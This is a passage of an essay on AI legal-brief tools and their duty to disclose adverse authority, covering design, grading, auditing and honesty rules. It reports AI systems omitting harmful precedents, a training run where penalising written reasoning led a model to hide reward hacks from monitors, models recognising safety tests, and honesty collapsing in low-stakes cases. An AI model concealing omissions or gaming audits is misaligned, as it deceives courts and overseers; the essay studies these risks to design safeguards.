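The forecast can still help the client decide what to do, such as how much to offer in a settlement. If the customer claims $20,000 and the company has a 40% chance of winning, the company should expect to lose about $12,000 on average, before costs. But the program that writes the brief does not need this number, and if nobody scores its drafts by their predicted chances, it cannot learn that omitting the Missouri decision raises them. The forecast must also assume that the company will disclose the decision. A forecast of 60%, based on silence, would put the expected loss at $8,000 and might lead the company to reject a reasonable settlement.

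Separation also means giving the search for opposing authority to a different program. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), in *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, propose an "AI ethics counsel", an agent that reviews the work of a firm's lawyers and other AI agents and sends warnings without being asked. They argue that a drafting agent already has other goals to optimize for, and that a firm can test and update a specialized ethics agent more easily. They also suggest having the ethics agent produce opposing authority and counterarguments automatically.

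O'Grady and O'Grady base their proposal partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A junior lawyer who finds several helpful cases may run out of time before looking for harmful ones. They expect an AI agent to avoid this if it is asked a neutral question, such as whether companies have a right to free speech, rather than asked for cases saying that they do. They also write that AI has no stake in the result unless people build one in. Training an advocate to win gives it a stake, so the search program should not share that training. O'Grady and O'Grady, one of whom runs a legal technology company, illustrate their proposal with invented examples but do not test it.

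A developer could reward the search program for finding the decisions that the customer's lawyer would most want to cite, much as debate training rewards a critic. This would also help the company, because its lawyer could prepare an answer to the Missouri decision before the customer's lawyer found it. But once the company's lawyer has read the decision, Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to disclose it. A firm that expects its opponent to miss such decisions therefore has a reason to turn the search off. The search should run by default, and the tool should record when anyone disables it.

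Lawyers can also undo the separation by pasting two drafts into a forecaster and filing the one with the better score. A vendor could make this harder by accepting only the facts of a case, not the text of a brief. But it could not stop law firms from buying the tool with the best win rate, so tools would again be selected for winning even if no program scored a draft.

Clients may also worry about software listening to their meetings. In one of O'Grady and O'Grady's examples, the ethics agent attends a meeting where an executive admits that the company dumped toxic waste, then messages the lawyer about the exceptions to confidentiality. Freedman feared that clients would stop confiding in lawyers who might report them, and software that might report them could have the same effect. The agent should therefore report only to the lawyer and have no way to contact the court.

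### Rewarding the work instead of the win

A single win or loss is weak evidence of a brief's quality. If the company's candid brief has a 40% chance of winning, training on results will count it as a failure more often than a success. A developer could instead have a grader check whether the brief states the law accurately, answers the strongest decision against it, and supports its factual claims with evidence. A candid brief could then score well even if the client lost.

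The best evidence for this approach comes from mathematics. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained one grader on whether each step of a solution was right and another on whether the final answer was right. When choosing among many solutions, the step grader picked a correct one for about 78% of problems and the final-answer grader for about 72%. Legal arguments are harder to grade this way because competent lawyers can disagree about whether a step is sound.

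Woo and colleagues' study shows how easily winning can become a criterion again. They had a language model, o3-mini, grade the headings in Supreme Court briefs from 1 to 5, using published guides to legal writing. GPT-4o's summary headings averaged 4.3, compared with 3.4 for those by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. A common criticism of the lawyers' headings was that they were not persuasive enough. GPT-4o may write better headings, or the grader may have favored another model's style. Human raters often disagreed, so their scores could not show which explanation was right.

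Developers have no obvious reason to expect a grader that rewards persuasive phrasing to also reward candor. A better marking scheme would give points for presenting the Missouri decision fairly and answering it well. The grader would need a copy of the decision, which the separate search could also supply. Developers should still check the results of real cases to see whether highly graded briefs lose unusually often, because a brief can be accurate and thorough but fail to answer the question that worries the judge.

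### Why punishing an admission can hide the fault

Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering. An AI advocate might write that it will leave out the Missouri decision because it hurts the client. A developer who found this might lower the model's score whenever such a sentence appeared. The model could then learn to leave out the decision without mentioning the omission in its reasoning.

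Something similar happened at Google, where a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

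If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and that number had then grown by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions, it would have admitted to about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A supervisor who counted only the admissions would think the model had improved slightly, even though the shortcuts it didn't admit to had risen from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

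It is safer for developers to leave an AI advocate's written reasoning out of the score and use it only to look for problems. They can instead score whether the brief discusses the decisions on the lawyer's list. Even if the advocate stops mentioning an omission in its reasoning, someone who already knows which decisions should be in the brief can still find it. Search logs call for the same caution, because an advocate rewarded for logs that look thorough may learn to produce them whether or not its searches were thorough.

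### Testing for what is missing

Auditors can test the tool on files for which experienced lawyers have already found the controlling decisions. They run each file twice, once with the tool working for the storage company and once for the customer. If the tool cites the Missouri decision in 95% of the customer's briefs but only 60% of the company's, it can evidently find the decision, so poor searching does not explain the gap. With 200 different files run for each side, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight percentage points.

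Before counting a gap as a fault, the auditors have to separate decisions the lawyer must disclose from those the lawyer may omit. A large gap for decisions like the Kansas one is ordinary advocacy. Reporting it would still help judges and opponents by showing how one-sided a tool's briefs are when they break no rule.

If developers can see the test files, they may tune the tool to pass. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems can sometimes recognize a safety test. Auditors should therefore also take a random sample of briefs that the tool wrote for real cases and have someone else research the same questions. This is expensive, and it requires firms to share files that may be confidential. A firm could have its own lawyers do it, but they might be reluctant to find that an old brief had misled a judge.

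### Whose agent should the tool be?

None of these designs settles what duties the tool has, or to whom. Developers of general AI models have published rules on honesty, but they did not write them mainly for courts. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it deals with, including through selective framing. This standard covers only sincere statements, so arguing one side or writing a persuasive essay at a user's request does not count as lying. Under the constitution, Claude should also meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not deceiving third parties for a client.

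Under these rules, Claude could write a one-sided brief for the storage company. The ban on deceiving third parties should keep it from citing invented decisions to the judge. The constitution does not specifically address adverse authority, but a conscientious lawyer would disclose the Missouri decision, so Claude presumably should too.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts more weight on honesty toward the user. Under the 2025 versions, a model should by default not mislead the user by making false statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It should also generally help users who want arguments for a point of view. The judge who reads a brief is not the user, so these rules do not directly cover what the brief omits.

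Yet honesty toward the user could prevent many of these omissions. An honest program would have shown the lawyer the Missouri decision prominently instead of ranking it 43rd, and the lawyer would then have had to disclose it. A tool supervised by a lawyer can work only for the client, as long as it tells the lawyer everything relevant and leaves the lawyer to deal with the court. This does not work for people without lawyers, because Rule 3.3 does not bind them.

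Kolt and colleagues propose filling that gap through their field, legal alignment, which studies how AI systems can follow legal rules and use legal methods. One approach is to design a system to follow the rules that would apply if it were a human, even if the law does not bind it. An AI advocate built this way would follow Rule 3.3 whether or not a lawyer was using it. They also propose using methods of legal interpretation to guide AI decisions, and legal concepts as models for trust and cooperation. They call the law a "lower bound", so developers can require more of a system than the law does.

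Someone would first have to translate the rules into terms a program can apply. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that human concepts such as intent do not always suit AI, and the word "knowingly" in Rule 3.3 has the same problem. A developer could treat a court decision as known if the program retrieved it at any point, including the one ranked 43rd. The program would also have to work out which jurisdiction's rules apply, because one that followed Missouri's rules in an English court would disclose too little.

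*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) describes law as a coach for AI as well as an umpire. Lawmakers and judges have spent centuries working out what an agent owes to the person it serves and to everyone else, and AI systems can learn from the written record. In Boeglin's example, ChatGPT books a hotel for a user. It should serve the user, so it should not choose a worse room that earns OpenAI a higher commission. It also should not blackmail the hotel to get a discount, even if the user would not mind.

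A vendor also has interests in litigation, and it might want its tool to recommend settling difficult cases because losses would lower its advertised win rate. Under Boeglin's approach, the tool should put the client's interests ahead of the vendor's while respecting its duties to the court. But the law does not forbid every kind of misleading advocacy, so an AI advocate that learned only from lawyers' rules would learn that it may leave out the Kansas decision.

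In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models can follow the rules of different professions. They used 24 professional and regulatory documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. In their account of legal honesty, candor to the court comes first, ahead of any duty to tell clients unwelcome truths. They then asked 12 models what they would do in realistic situations, and three AI judges compared the answers with the professional rule.

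In the main test, the models averaged 99.1% on legal honesty, but this covered only five scenarios. In the one the paper prints, a client asks a solicitor about the chances of winning a trial, which tests honesty to the client rather than candor to the court. No lawyer checked the scenarios.

A second experiment varied how much was at stake without changing what the rule required. The average for legal honesty was 84.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 100% when the stakes were high to 19.7% when they were low. If AI advocates behave like this, small cases are the main concern. An opponent in a dispute over $20,000 of furniture is less likely to pay for thorough research than one in a dispute over $20 million. Audits that use only major lawsuits could therefore miss most of the problem.

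### The client who can least afford a half-hearted advocate

A tool designed to put the court first could hurt the people who most need an advocate. A wealthy company can hire lawyers to make any arguments its software leaves out, but an accused person with an overworked public defender may depend heavily on the office's AI tool. If that tool leaves out arguments because its analysis points to guilt, it takes over part of the jury's job, possibly without anyone noticing.

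How serious this is depends on how the developer puts the court first. Suppose a defense tool gives a weight of *w* to a correct verdict and 1 − *w* to an acquittal. It estimates that the client is 90% likely to be guilty. An argument that raises the chance of acquittal by *x*, whether or not the client is guilty, lowers the chance of a correct verdict by

0.9*x* − 0.1*x* = 0.8*x*.

The argument lowers the tool's score if

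0.8*wx* > (1 − *w*)*x*,

which means that *w* is greater than 5/9. Above that weight, the tool would do best by leaving out every such argument, including a sound objection to an illegal search. The client would have an advocate whose score went up when it did its job badly.

A hard constraint does not have this effect. The tool may not invent a precedent or conceal a controlling one, but within those limits it makes the best case it can, even if it estimates that the defendant is probably guilty. The defendant loses only tactics that a human lawyer could not use either. The tool should not volunteer damaging facts that the lawyer may lawfully keep confidential, and it should make the prosecution prove its case. If it declines to write something, it should tell the lawyer, who can then decide whether to write it.

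The worry about richer opponents is harder to answer. If public defenders and legal aid offices buy a tool with strict checks while large firms build their own without them, only the public defenders and legal aid lawyers will reliably disclose court decisions that hurt their clients. Kazeev and Phan also expect users to abandon an assistant that lectures them for one that doesn't, and accept that developers will have to compromise on how strictly they enforce honesty. Under a voluntary standard, the vendors with the strictest checks could therefore end up with the fewest customers. To prevent this, courts and bar regulators would have to apply the same duties to every lawyer's filings, whichever tool produced them.

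Giving weaker clients a good search tool would also help. O'Grady and O'Grady suggest that state bars could offer lawyers an AI ethics counsel cheaply or for free, and a bar could offer a search for adverse authority in the same way. In the storage example, omitting the Missouri decision benefited the company only if the chance that nobody noticed was above one-third. If the customer's lawyer had a tool with an 80% chance of finding the decision, the chance that nobody noticed would be at most 20%. The company would then do better by disclosing the decision, even if its own AI advocate had no limits.
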